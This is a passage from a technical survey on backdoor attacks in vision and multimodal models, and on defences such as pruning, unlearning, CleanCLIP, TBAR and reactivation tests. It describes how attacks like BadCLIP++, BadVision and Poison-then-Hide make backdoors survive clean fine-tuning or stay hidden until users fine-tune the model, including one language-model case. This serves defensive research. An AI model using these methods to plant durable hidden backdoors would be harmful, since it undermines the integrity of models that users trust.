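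The study found that existing defences do especially badly against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. Orthogonality is therefore common among backdoors but not universal.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) gives more direct evidence that clean images mostly bypass a conventional backdoor. When 20,000 clean ImageNet images were run through models with conventional backdoors, the channels involved in the backdoor ranked near the bottom in their contribution to the output. The paper studies distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. The new model can't learn the backdoor this way if clean images never activate it. The paper's own attack survives clean distillation because it uses channels that clean images also activate, though its success depends on which clean images the user chooses.

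Low orthogonality means that clean training affects the backdoor. This can make the backdoor harder to remove, because clean training reinforces it when $\cos\varphi$ is negative. When $\cos\varphi$ is positive, clean training weakens the backdoor. An attacker who can get a negative $\cos\varphi$ is therefore better off than one who relies on clean training having no effect on the backdoor.

### Attacks that place the trigger among real target images

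BadCLIP (Liang et al., 2024) aims for this kind of overlap. The attacker optimises a patch against a clean CLIP model so that triggered images match both descriptions and real pictures of the target, here a banana. This is the "dual embedding" in the paper's title. Poisoned training then needs to change the model less, because triggered images already have features near those of real bananas. Later fine-tuning on clean data has to keep real bananas recognisable, so it tends to keep that region of feature space labelled "banana".

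BadCLIP++ tightens this idea by drawing all triggered images into a compact cluster and moving the cluster's centre close to the average banana embedding. If the attacker controls the training, it also adds two loss terms. One keeps poisoned images close to their captions, and the other penalises changes to weights that matter for the clean task.

Liang and colleagues also try to prove that such a backdoor persists. Let $u$ be the vector from the average non-target features to the average target features, with length $m$. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the average triggered image and the average target image, with length at most $\varepsilon$. Clean training pushes real target images along $u$, while the backdoor's own loss would push triggered images along $u + \Delta$. A matrix $G$ describes how changes in the weights move the features, and its eigenvalues lie between $\sigma_{\min}$ and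 $\sigma_{\max}$. The agreement between the two pushes is then at least

$$u^{\top}G\,(u+\Delta) \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}m^2 - \sigma_{\max}\,m\,\varepsilon ,$$

which is positive when $m > (\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min})\,\varepsilon$. If the ratio of eigenvalues is 10 and the classes are a distance of 1 apart, the triggered cluster has to be within 0.1 of the real target images.

The second part of the argument concerns curvature. Let $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the backdoor's loss, which rises as the backdoor weakens, and let $g_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be its gradient. One clean step changes it by at most

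$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{bd}} \;\le\; -\eta\; g_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot g \;+\; \tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is now the curvature of $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$. The right-hand side is zero or negative as long as

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{2\,g_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot g}{\kappa\,\lVert g\rVert^2} .$$

Halving the curvature of the loss doubles the highest learning rate at which the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, which is why BadCLIP++ steers the poisoned model into a flat region of the loss.

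The proof is much narrower than the claim that clean fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor. It assumes that

- the loss that ties poisoned images to their captions is already very small and stays small during fine-tuning;
- each clean update is short enough to keep the weights in that region;
- no direction in feature space is nearly impossible to move by changing the weights ($\sigma_{\min} > 0$).

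Whether the second assumption holds depends on how the user fine-tunes the encoder. Liang and colleagues say that their two extra training terms enforce it in practice, but those terms apply only during the attacker's training. The theorem also assumes that the clean loss is CLIP's own loss on captioned images, including real examples of the target. It therefore doesn't cover a user who attaches a new head and trains on images that don't show the target. Also, if the two gradients are orthogonal, the largest learning rate the theorem allows is zero.

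The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CLIP ResNet-50 models on clean data and tested them on ImageNet with text prompts.

| Attack | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.00% | 64.52% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 57.85% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 32.45% |
| SIG | 89.48% | 80.38% |
| ISSBA | 50.28% | 3.80% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 53.21% |
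| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The fine-tuning was strong enough to cut the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 59.69% to 55.38%, but a plain BadNets patch still worked on almost two thirds of images. A high ASR before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of persistence, since WaNet's ASR started nine points above SIG's and ended 48 points below it.

Most of BadCLIP++'s persistence doesn't require control over training. With only the optimised trigger, the blended captions and the careful choice of images to poison, the ASR was 98.92% before fine-tuning and 93.41% after. The two training terms added the last few points. Someone who can only poison a web dataset could therefore leave a backdoor that survives this kind of fine-tuning.

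*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack on encoders that process images for language models. The attacker picks a target image and, with the encoder's weights fixed, searches for an almost invisible pattern that moves any picture's features towards the target's. The attacker then trains the encoder so that the features of pictures with the pattern match those of the target. Given such a picture, the language model describes the target image instead of what the picture shows. After three epochs of fine-tuning on 30,000 clean Flickr images, the average attack success rate was still 94.17%.

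Part of that persistence may come from the trigger itself, which already pushes the clean encoder's features in the direction the attacker wants. Undoing the attacker's weight changes would therefore leave some of the effect in place. It would still remove much of it, because Liu and Zhang found that such faint patterns work far less well on a clean encoder. The test was also short, at only three epochs.

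### When plain fine-tuning does remove the backdoor

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), which aims to build a more durable attack. It points out that earlier attacks on pretrained models assumed either that the user would freeze part of the encoder or that the new task would resemble the old one. The attack success rate of one of them, Latent Backdoor, falls from 99% to 0% when the user trains every layer.

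Their own tests of earlier attacks gave similar results. They fine-tuned whole ResNet-50 encoders on RESISC, a set of satellite and aerial images in 45 classes. The success rate of an attack called FAB dropped from 97.25% to 22.40%. That of NeuBA, which aims to cause any error rather than a chosen class, dropped from 97.81% to 7.46%. They also tried random noise and a wave pattern as triggers in their own method. Both could work well in the poisoned encoder, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect.

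Differences in training may explain why these results seem inconsistent with the BadNets patch that kept 64.52% in CLIP. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model that continued to do the same task, with class weights from text. Jin and colleagues adapted the encoder to a new kind of image and a new set of classes, which requires larger changes. A new head also starts with random weights and large errors, so $\lVert g\rVert$ is large when the backdoor is most exposed.

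Poison-then-Hide survives clean fine-tuning because the attacker prepares for the user's task. The attacker collects a small dataset of the same kind, trains several copies of the encoder on it to imitate what users might do, and optimises one trigger to work on all the copies. They then train the encoder on the real task and the backdoor together, and suppress the backdoor before release. On RESISC, the user's clean fine-tuning reactivated the backdoor, raising the ASR from 0.01% in the published encoder to 87.05%.

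Jin and colleagues saved the poisoned encoder at different stages of poisoning and found that versions with higher accuracy on the real task tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). They suggest that the backdoor in these versions shares features with the clean task, features that fine-tuning preserves. BadCLIP gets the same advantage by placing its trigger near real target images.

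The attack was weaker on transformers. In the table, the attacker prepared the attack on RESISC and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, a different set of aerial photos that also has a "parking lot" class. The flip rate counts only images from non-target classes that the model assigned to the target class with the trigger but not without it.

| Encoder | CA | ASR | Flip rate | Best flip rate of any earlier attack |
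|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% | 1.3% |
| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% | 5.3% |

Jin and colleagues suspect that CLIP's features shift more during clean fine-tuning. The CLIP figure also varied between runs, with a margin of about 17 points either way. For earlier attacks on the two transformers, ordinary full fine-tuning on a new task clearly removed almost all of the backdoor.

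### Layers, learning rate, epochs and data

Whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning seems to depend mostly on which layers the user trains. If the encoder is frozen, how the user trains the head hardly affects the backdoor. In BadEncoder's tests, the attack success rate was about the same whether the head was trained for 100 or 500 epochs, and raising the head's learning rate tenfold only lowered it from 99.73% to 93.96%. Training all layers completely removed the backdoor planted by Latent Backdoor.

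An attacker can exploit the cases in between by hiding the backdoor where fine-tuning changes little. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) did this with robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. It measured which modules barely change during normal fine-tuning and put the backdoor only in those. After clean fine-tuning, the average ASR on one set of simulated tasks was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack. In the first-order formula, this choice of weights keeps $\nabla M\cdot\Delta\theta$ small by keeping $\Delta\theta$ small.

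For the same reason, updating few weights is a poor way to remove a backdoor. Jin and colleagues adapted a poisoned ResNet-18 with LoRA, changing 2.54% of the parameters, and the ASR was still 54.98% afterwards. This was a single run on a CNN, so it doesn't show whether LoRA is better or worse than full fine-tuning.

A higher learning rate and more epochs should both weaken a backdoor, and based on the curvature term, the learning rate probably matters more. There is little evidence for this in pretrained vision transformers, because the main comparisons of persistent attacks use only one fine-tuning recipe per experiment. Users also can't simply raise the learning rate until the backdoor is gone, because large steps damage the pretrained features they need.

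More clean data helps mainly by allowing more training steps, unless the new images are directly related to the backdoor. Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor could disappear when most of the images the attacker had poisoned reappeared in the user's data with correct labels. The difference between the user's task and the attacker's also matters. Jin and colleagues' attack had a flip rate of 45.22% when the user fine-tuned on SVHN, the dataset it was built for, but 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on MNIST, which has the same ten digits in handwriting.

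Clean data from the original task can even preserve a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), further training of a small language model on mathematics and programming lowered the ASR to 67% and accuracy on the original task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, to 81%. Mixing clean film reviews back into the training data raised accuracy to 88% and the ASR to 100%. The trigger was designed so that its gradients align with those of the clean task, so training on the reviews also restored the backdoor.

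## Keeping a backdoor out during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards

Fine-tuning on clean data alone doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so researchers have developed defences for use during and after training. A user who distrusts the training data can change the training procedure so that the model doesn't learn the trigger. If the model already has a backdoor, the user can try purification, which changes the model to remove the backdoor while keeping its clean accuracy (CA).

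### Why pruning suits convolutional networks better

Many purification methods for CNNs look for a few channels that respond to the trigger and prune them by setting them to zero. A trigger detector can occupy one or a few channels because each channel has its own filter, and batch normalisation and ReLU act on each channel separately.

*BackdoorBench* points out that three such methods, ANP, EP and BNP, rely on information from batch normalisation layers. A standard ViT instead uses layer normalisation, which rescales all the numbers in a token together, so these methods need changes before they can run on it. The modern CNN ConvNeXt also uses layer normalisation, so attention isn't the cause of this problem.

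Another problem is that a single coordinate of a ViT's residual stream doesn't have to mean anything. Suppose a matrix $W$ writes into the stream and a later matrix $V$ reads from it. Take any rotation $Q$ and replace $W$ with $QW$ and $V$ with $VQ^{\top}$. Then

$$VQ^{\top}\,QW = VW,$$

so the network computes the same function (apart from details of the normalisation), although every coordinate now holds a mixture of the old ones. Training may still favour some coordinates, but nothing forces it to put the trigger on one of them.

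If the trigger's direction is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, pruning 77 of them removes only about 10% of its push towards the target class, along with about 10% of everything else in the token. Removing the direction itself takes away only one of the 768 dimensions. Consistent with this, Karayalçin and colleagues removed one direction from the weights of backdoored ViTs and lost less than a point of clean accuracy on average. Pruning makes more sense inside a ViT's MLPs, where a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, but He and colleagues found that patch triggers in CLIP act mainly through attention heads.

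There is little direct evidence on pruning in ViTs. In *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, Li (2024) tried to apply the pruning method RNP to ViTs but couldn't get it to work, even after masking the features of linear layers instead of normalisation layers. Li also cites tests by Mo and colleagues in which defences adapted from CNNs left ViTs with a high attack success rate (ASR), low clean accuracy or both.

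Methods that retrain the weights instead of pruning them don't show the same clear disadvantage. I-BAU searches for small image changes that alter the classification and trains the model to ignore them. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18, and Li tested it on a ViT-S, both with CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ASR after I-BAU, ResNet-18 | ASR after I-BAU, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, white square on the ViT | 1.5% | 10.1% |
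| Blended | 46.4% | 21.0% |
| ISSBA | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| SIG | 93.6% | 9.2% |

The attack settings differ between the two studies, so the table can't be used to rank the architectures. When Li replaced the white square with a grid pattern, the ASR after I-BAU rose from 10.1% to 91.8% on the same ViT, which is larger than most differences between the columns.

Pruning also fails on CNNs when the backdoor shares channels with the real task. In the ResNet-18 tests by Zhu and colleagues, the Narcissus attack still had an ASR above 97% after pruning with ANP, EP or RNP. Another pruning method, CLP, cut clean accuracy to 24% on a model with the Refool backdoor, and the trigger still worked every time.

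### Separating suspicious images during fine-tuning

Li's defence, interleaved ensemble unlearning, is for users who fine-tune a ViT on data that may contain poison. It doesn't require clean images or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the idea that a very small network can learn to label any image with a yellow square as a bus, but can't learn what a bus looks like.

In stage one, the user takes the first layer of a pretrained ViT, adds a classifier and trains this shallow model on the whole dataset for ten epochs. The model should then make high-confidence predictions on triggered images and low-confidence predictions on clean ones. The user then freezes it.

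In stage two, the shallow model screens every image before the main ViT trains on it. If the shallow model's highest class probability for an image is below a threshold, normally 0.95, the main ViT trains on the image as usual. Otherwise the image goes into a separate set. Whenever that set has enough images for a batch, the main ViT takes a gradient ascent step, which increases its loss on those images and makes it less likely to predict their dataset labels.

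Gradient ascent can ruin a model because the loss has no upper limit. Li therefore ties the learning rate for unlearning, $\eta_u$, to the loss $\ell$ on the previous batch of suspicious images:

$$\eta_u = \eta\cdot\max\!\left[\,6 - \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\sqrt2} - \ln K\right),\; 0.2\,\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate and $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the multiplier is 5.9 when the model fits the suspicious labels perfectly and about 5.5 when it guesses at random. It falls to 0.2 once the loss reaches about 5.7. Setting $\eta_u = \eta$ worked about as well on average, so the formula is not essential.

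The main ViT must also skip the suspicious images during ordinary training. Without this rule, it kept learning and unlearning the same images, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a BadNets patch attack fell from 98.2% to 81.5%.

Li tested the defence on a ViT-S against eleven attacks, mostly at a 10% poisoning rate. The comparison included ABL, which picks out the 1% of images with the lowest loss early in training and unlearns them at the end.

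| Dataset | No defence, ASR (CA) | I-BAU | ABL | Interleaved unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% (97.4%) | 31.6% (94.1%) | 58.2% (91.5%) | 0.2% (97.2%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 96.8% (66.0%) | 57.3% (53.2%) | 34.9% (59.9%) | 1.0% (64.3%) |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 99.5% (95.2%) | 8.1% (93.6%) | 35.5% (90.0%) | 12.0% (84.9%) |

The defence did worst on traffic signs because they are so simple that even a one-layer model learns many of them. Clean signs then look suspicious, and some triggered ones don't stand out. ISSBA's ASR on this dataset stayed at 100%. The defence also only partly stopped WaNet on CIFAR-10, cutting its ASR from 72.8% to 26.0%.

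Low poisoning rates cause a different problem, because the shallow model can flag more clean images than poisoned ones. With a BadNets patch at a 10% rate, it flagged about 4,700 of the 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and about 2,500 clean ones. At a 2% rate, it flagged about 750 of the 1,000 poisoned images and almost 4,500 clean ones, so roughly six out of seven images in the unlearning set were clean. The ASR was still only 1.3%, but clean accuracy dropped to 88.3%. A threshold of 0.99 might have avoided much of this loss. At the 10% rate, this threshold flagged far fewer clean images and still kept the ASR below 2% for all three attacks tested. On a dataset with no poison, it gave a clean accuracy of 97.9%.

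Other defences that rely on early training behaviour also depend on the poisoning rate. *BackdoorBench* ran ABL on a ResNet-18 against the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. All 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%.

The depth of the screening model also matters. When the model had two layers instead of one and the threshold was unchanged, Li's defence reduced clean accuracy to 56.1% on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, because the deeper model assigned high confidence to too many clean images. Raising the threshold to 0.99 brought accuracy back to 97.7%.

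Li also used the one-layer ViT to protect other architectures. Against the same patch, the ASR ended at about 1% on all five transformers, but at 7.2% on a ResNet-18 and 8.4% on a VGG-11. A defence built around a transformer can thus be less effective on CNNs.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* uses a deeper decoy, a branch of six transformer blocks meant to absorb the backdoor. For CNNs, the method uses a convolutional branch instead. The transformer branch cut the ASR of BadNets to about 1% or less on ViT-T, ViT-S and ViT-B, with little loss of clean accuracy. The paper suggests that the backdoor is easier to isolate during fine-tuning, because a clean pretrained model already has its ordinary knowledge before it is trained on the trigger. It tested only BadNets on these ViTs, so it doesn't show whether the decoy would also absorb a backdoor triggered by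 image warping.

### Repairing CLIP with clean data

CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues developed with a ResNet-50 image encoder, repairs a backdoored CLIP model by fine-tuning it on clean image-caption pairs with an additional loss. The ordinary CLIP loss compares images with captions. The added loss compares each image with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself:

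$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle C_j,\tilde C_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle C_j,\tilde C_k\rangle/\tau}}\right].$$

As before, $I_j$ and $C_j$ are the image and caption vectors in a batch of $B$ pairs, and the tilde marks the altered copies. The total loss is $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$, usually with both weights set to one. The added loss trains the encoder to organise images by their content without using any text, which should weaken the link between the trigger and the poisoned captions.

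Abdelraheem and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on vision transformers that they had backdoored with captioned images. They ran it for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs and compared it with plain fine-tuning on the same data. The table gives the ASR, with ImageNet accuracy in brackets.

| Repair | ViT-B/32, patch | ViT-B/32, blended | ViT-B/32, warp | ViT-L/14, patch | ViT-L/14, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
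| None | 84.5% (61.7%) | 99.7% (61.4%) | 93.1% (61.3%) | 99.9% (74.9%) | 100.0% (74.8%) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.7% (51.4%) | 2.0% (51.8%) | 0.1% (51.6%) | 58.0% (69.7%) | 93.3% (71.2%) |
| CleanCLIP | 4.1% (51.4%) | 0.1% (51.0%) | 0.0% (51.1%) | 1.4% (69.0%) | 73.6% (70.6%) |

On ViT-B/32, plain fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). It also caused almost all of the ten-point drop in accuracy, since CleanCLIP's accuracy was nearly the same. On ViT-L/14, CleanCLIP's added loss term cut the ASR of the patch from 58.0% to 1.4%. It did not stop BadCLIP, whose triggered images already lie close to real pictures of the target.

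The damage extends beyond ImageNet. Using CleanCLIP to repair the ViT-B/32 model that had the blended backdoor lowered the model's text-prompt accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.7% to 52.3%. This loss is serious because people often choose CLIP to handle many tasks without further training.

*Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that earlier repairs such as CleanCLIP fail against simple triggers with a regular structure. Its method fine-tunes the whole model, pushing its image and text vectors away from those of the poisoned model and using the ordinary CLIP loss to recover accuracy. The method still needs image-caption pairs, but synthetic ones can be enough.

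Repulsive visual prompt tuning freezes CLIP's weights and learns a small number of extra tokens for the image encoder from a few labelled clean images per class. The training loss rewards correct classification and pushes the features in deeper layers away from their original values, so that mainly the information needed for the task remains. This requires much less data and computing than fine-tuning the whole encoder. However, the backdoored weights stay in the model, so the protection lasts only as long as the user keeps the extra tokens.

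### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

TBAR, the method of Abdelraheem and colleagues, starts with a step that looks counterproductive. The user briefly fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered images labelled with the target class, which strengthens the backdoor. If $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ the weights after this extra training, their difference is the trigger vector:

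$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b .$$

The user then moves the original backdoored weights in the opposite direction:

$$\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t .$$

A search on held-out images sets the number $\alpha$, which decides how far to go.

Suppose a model has only two weights, one for ordinary content and one for the trigger, with values $(2, 3)$. Extra training on triggered images moves them to $(2.1, 3.5)$, so the trigger vector is $(0.1, 0.5)$. Subtracting it six times from the original weights gives $(1.4, 0)$. This removes the backdoor but also reduces the content weight by 30%, because the trigger vector includes some ordinary content. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that mixing clean images into the extra training gave worse results, which makes sense if clean images add more ordinary content to the vector.

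The method works well only if the weight changes for clean and triggered images are largely separate, a property called weight disentanglement. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, $\tau_c$ a vector for the clean task and $\tau_t$ one for the trigger. Perfect disentanglement means that

$$f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean,}\\ f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger.}\end{cases}$$

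To test this, Abdelraheem and colleagues scaled $\hat\tau_t$ until subtracting it brought the ASR to zero, and used the result as $\tau_t$. They defined the rest of the change from fine-tuning as $\tau_c = \theta_b - \theta_0 - \tau_t$. They then measured how often the two sides of the equation gave different classes for many values of $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$, and found low disagreement over a large region.

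At $\alpha_c = \alpha_t = 1$, the combined model is the backdoored one and the model with $\tau_c$ alone is the repaired one, so their agreement on clean images shows only that the repair changed few predictions. The test on triggered images also shows that $\tau_t$ contains the backdoor, because adding $\tau_t$ alone to the clean pretrained model makes it treat these images much as the backdoored model does.

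Given the true trigger and 2,000 triggered images, TBAR removed more than 97% of the ASR in all nine tests on CLIP ViT-B/32 classifiers. The tests covered three datasets and three triggers, and the highest remaining ASR was 1.96%. The repaired models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy.

Those percentages make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is, because CLIP was already fairly accurate before fine-tuning. On SUN397, fine-tuning on data with the patch raised accuracy from 61.5% to 74.4%, and the repair then lowered it to 70.7%. The repaired model kept 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy but only about 71% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

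Trigger vectors also partly transfer between models. A vector from a backdoored ImageNet model cut the patch trigger's ASR to 0.02% on a CIFAR-100 model with the same target class, and to 0.99% on a SUN397 model with a different target class. The vector must therefore contain some information about the trigger that doesn't depend on the target. For the blended trigger on SUN397, though, clean accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 62.9%.

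TBAR doesn't depend on the transformer design. It reduced the ASR to about 5% or less on a CLIP ConvNeXt, although clean accuracy on SUN397 with the patch trigger fell by 9.5 points. The method uses a direction in weight space, which can involve any combination of weights, so the trigger doesn't need to be encoded in particular channels.

Most users don't have the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore combined TBAR with DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detection method, which searches for the smallest pattern that gives many different images nearly the same features. The user pastes this pattern onto clean images, treats the class the model assigns them as the target, and uses these images in place of the real triggered ones. Because the reconstructed pattern is imperfect, the user keeps increasing $\alpha$ for about ten more steps after the pattern stops working, as long as clean accuracy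 stays above a set limit.

The next table uses the same backdoored models as the CleanCLIP comparison. With a known trigger, TBAR needed only 1,500 triggered pairs.

| TBAR | ViT-B/32, patch | ViT-B/32, blended | ViT-B/32, warp | ViT-L/14, patch | ViT-L/14, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known trigger | 0.4% (59.3%) | 0.1% (60.5%) | 0.1% (60.1%) | 0.1% (74.2%) | 0.1% (72.7%) |
| Reconstructed trigger | 0.3% (60.3%) | 0.9% (55.6%) | 0.6% (56.9%) | 15.3% (74.3%) | not possible |

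With a reconstructed trigger, TBAR still kept more accuracy than CleanCLIP in all four tests where both worked. It fails completely against BadCLIP because DECREE doesn't find that backdoor. SIG's faint stripes also caused trouble. The reconstructed pattern made the model answer "television", but it did the same to the original CLIP model, so it had exposed an existing quirk rather than the attacker's target. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the true target, "banana", by comparing the class scores of the clean and backdoored models, but a user who has the clean model would often do better to use it instead.

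Gradient ascent on the triggered pairs is a simpler alternative that also worked well when the trigger was known, but clean accuracy often dropped sharply if it ran for more than an epoch or two. With a reconstructed blended trigger on ViT-B/32, gradient ascent left an ASR of 76.4%, compared with 0.9% for TBAR.

### Reactivation as a test of repair

A low ASR after purification doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. A backdoor that seemed to be removed can return, which is called reactivation. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses reactivation to test how thorough a purification was.

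Their retuning test trains the repaired model for a few epochs on a small dataset that includes a few triggered images with the target label. A model that never had the backdoor learns little from so few examples. If the repaired model quickly regains a high ASR, it must have kept something that makes the backdoor easy to relearn. The test needs a clean model for comparison because any network would learn the trigger from enough poisoned images.

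On ResNets and a DenseNet, every purification method that Min and colleagues examined had reached a low ASR but failed this test. Average ASR rose again to about 82% in models purified with the pruning method ANP and about 85% in those purified with the fine-tuning method FST. One idealised repair, which fine-tuned the model on real triggered images with their *correct* labels, passed. On a ResNet-18, its average ASR rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

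To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model $\theta_b$ and the repaired model $\theta_p$:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_b + t\,\theta_p .$$

With the ordinary repairs, the ASR passed 20% before the backdoored model made up half of the mixture, whereas with the idealised repair it stayed at 2% or below until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. Ordinary purification apparently stops as soon as the trigger no longer works, which leaves the weights close to ones with which it does work.

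Their own method, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to move the weights further away. It first reconstructs the trigger and gives the reconstructed triggered images their correct labels. At each training step it shifts the weights a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_b-\theta}{\lVert\theta_b-\theta\rVert}\right).$$

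The trigger works better at the shifted parameters than at $\theta$, so the gradient keeps pushing against the backdoor after the backdoor has stopped working at $\theta$. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate with PAM after retuning was below 5% on all the networks tested.

The retuning test requires access to the weights, which an outside attacker usually lacks, so Min and colleagues also tested whether small changes to triggered images could have the same effect on a repaired model that the attacker can only query. These changes raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points. They had little effect on a clean model, so they weren't ordinary adversarial examples.

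Zhu and colleagues repeated both tests on a ResNet-18 with ten attacks. The table gives averages, including those for their own method, BI-BAU, in the version that isn't given the target class.

| Repair | CA | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR in the query test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real triggered images, correct labels | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| BTI-DBF, reconstructs the trigger | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
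| ANP, prunes | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| RNP, prunes | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| SAU, adversarial training | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

Retuning still brought Refool's ASR back up to 70.8% after the idealised repair, so a high ASR after retuning doesn't always mean that the repair was done poorly. PAM's results also vary widely between research groups. For a BadNets patch on a ResNet-18, Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of 58.1% after retuning, whereas Min and colleagues report 1.5% and 3.9% at two poisoning rates.

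### Training against imitated triggers

BI-BAU aims to repair a model so that later attempts to reactivate the backdoor fail. Zhu and colleagues treat the model's history as three successive tasks: learning the clean task, learning the backdoor and unlearning the backdoor. The repair is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered images.

They derive their conditions from an approximation in which the network's output changes linearly with its weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean task, $\theta_b$ those after the backdoor task, and $x_u$ an image used for unlearning. The conditions are

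$$\nabla_\theta f(x_u) \parallel (\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \nabla_\theta f(x_u) \perp (\theta_c-\theta_0).$$

Training on the unlearning images should move the weights in the opposite direction to the backdoor's change, and orthogonally to the changes that taught the model its real task. Both conditions can hold only if the backdoor's changes are orthogonal to the real task's. If they overlap, undoing all of the backdoor also undoes some of what the model learned for its real task.

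Real triggered images would work best for this, but the user doesn't have the trigger or a clean model. Since the user has only a small clean dataset (5% of the training data in these experiments), BI-BAU has to imitate triggered images. It alternates between two steps.

In the first step, it keeps the current model fixed and searches for a small change to each clean image $x$. The changed image $\tilde x$ should make the original backdoored model $f_b$ choose the target class $y_t$, while the current model still recognises what the picture shows. The search maximises

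$$-\,\ell\big(f_b(\tilde x),\,y_t\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{content}} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{direction}} .$$

The content term penalises changes that make the current model lose the original object. The direction term is

$$\ell_{\text{direction}} = \big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\; w_b-w\big\rangle - \cos\!\big(\beta + k\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big),$$

where $z$ gives the features, $w_b$ and $w$ are the head's weights in the backdoored and current models, and $\beta$ is the angle between the feature change and the clean features. The inner product rewards feature changes that follow the backdoor. At $k=1$, the cosine term is largest when the feature change is at right angles to the clean features, so the image keeps most of its content.

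In the second step, BI-BAU trains the current model to give $\tilde x$ its true label $y$. It minimises

$$\ell\big(f(\tilde x),\,y\big) + \frac{\gamma_1}{1+(\theta_b-\theta)^{\top}F_u(\theta_b-\theta)} + \gamma_2\,(\theta_b-\theta)^{\top}F_c(\theta_b-\theta),$$

together with the ordinary loss on clean images. The matrices $F_u$ and $F_c$ measure how strongly each weight affects predictions on the imitated triggered images and on clean images. The $\gamma_1$ term encourages the model to change weights that matter for the backdoor, and the $\gamma_2$ term discourages it from changing weights that matter for the real task. The new model then goes back to the first step.

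If the user doesn't know the target class, the search looks for changes that make the backdoored model give any wrong answer. In a test on four attacks with a ResNet-18, the average ASR after retuning was 5.5% for full BI-BAU and 65.7% for ordinary adversarial training without the extra terms.

Zhu and colleagues also repaired the CLIP ViT-B/32 classifiers that they had fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-10. "Retuned" is the ASR after the retuning test.

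| Attack | CA before | Target known: CA | ASR | Retuned | Target unknown: CA | ASR | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 3.3% | 55.0% |
| Blended | 95.3% | 82.8% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 73.0% | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| WaNet | 94.2% | 92.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 90.0% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Refool | 95.6% | 94.5% | 1.9% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 3.8% | 26.2% |
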